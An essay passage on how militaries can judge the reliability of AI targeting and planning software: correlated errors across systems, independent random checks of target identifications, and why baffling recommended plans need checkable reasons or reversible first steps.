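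Agreement among several systems also becomes weaker evidence that a recommendation is right. All of them will have learned from past wars and exercises, so a new tactic could make them all wrong at once. Their errors may be most alike in the first weeks of a conflict, before any of them has data from it.

Evidence about a particular target remains more useful in a new war, because the meaning of a recent photograph of a playground doesn't change. Limits on use and reversible steps also remain useful, since neither depends on knowing how accurate the system is. A cautious army would permit only a few uses of the system at first and allow more as results came in.

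A headquarters can quickly build a record of how accurate the software's identifications are. If it handles 1,000 targets a day, it could pick 50 at random and have a separate team check each one from the original sources before any strike. After six days it would have 300 checked cases. Three errors among the first 50 would suggest an error rate between 1 and 17 per cent, which is enough to rule out claims of near perfection. The team would need sources that the software had not used, or it would repeat the software's mistakes. The checks would also have to continue, because an enemy who learns what the software looks for will change its behaviour.

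Commanders can't rely on a track record to judge recommended courses of action, because a campaign yields one result, and that result may be luck. A commander who receives a baffling plan in the first week has no record to go by and little reason to trust agreement among the systems. Unless the plan can start with a step that is easy to reverse, the commander should insist on a reason that the staff can check. Sherman was willing to follow Grant's plan at Vicksburg, which he disliked, because he had already fought alongside Grant for about a year.
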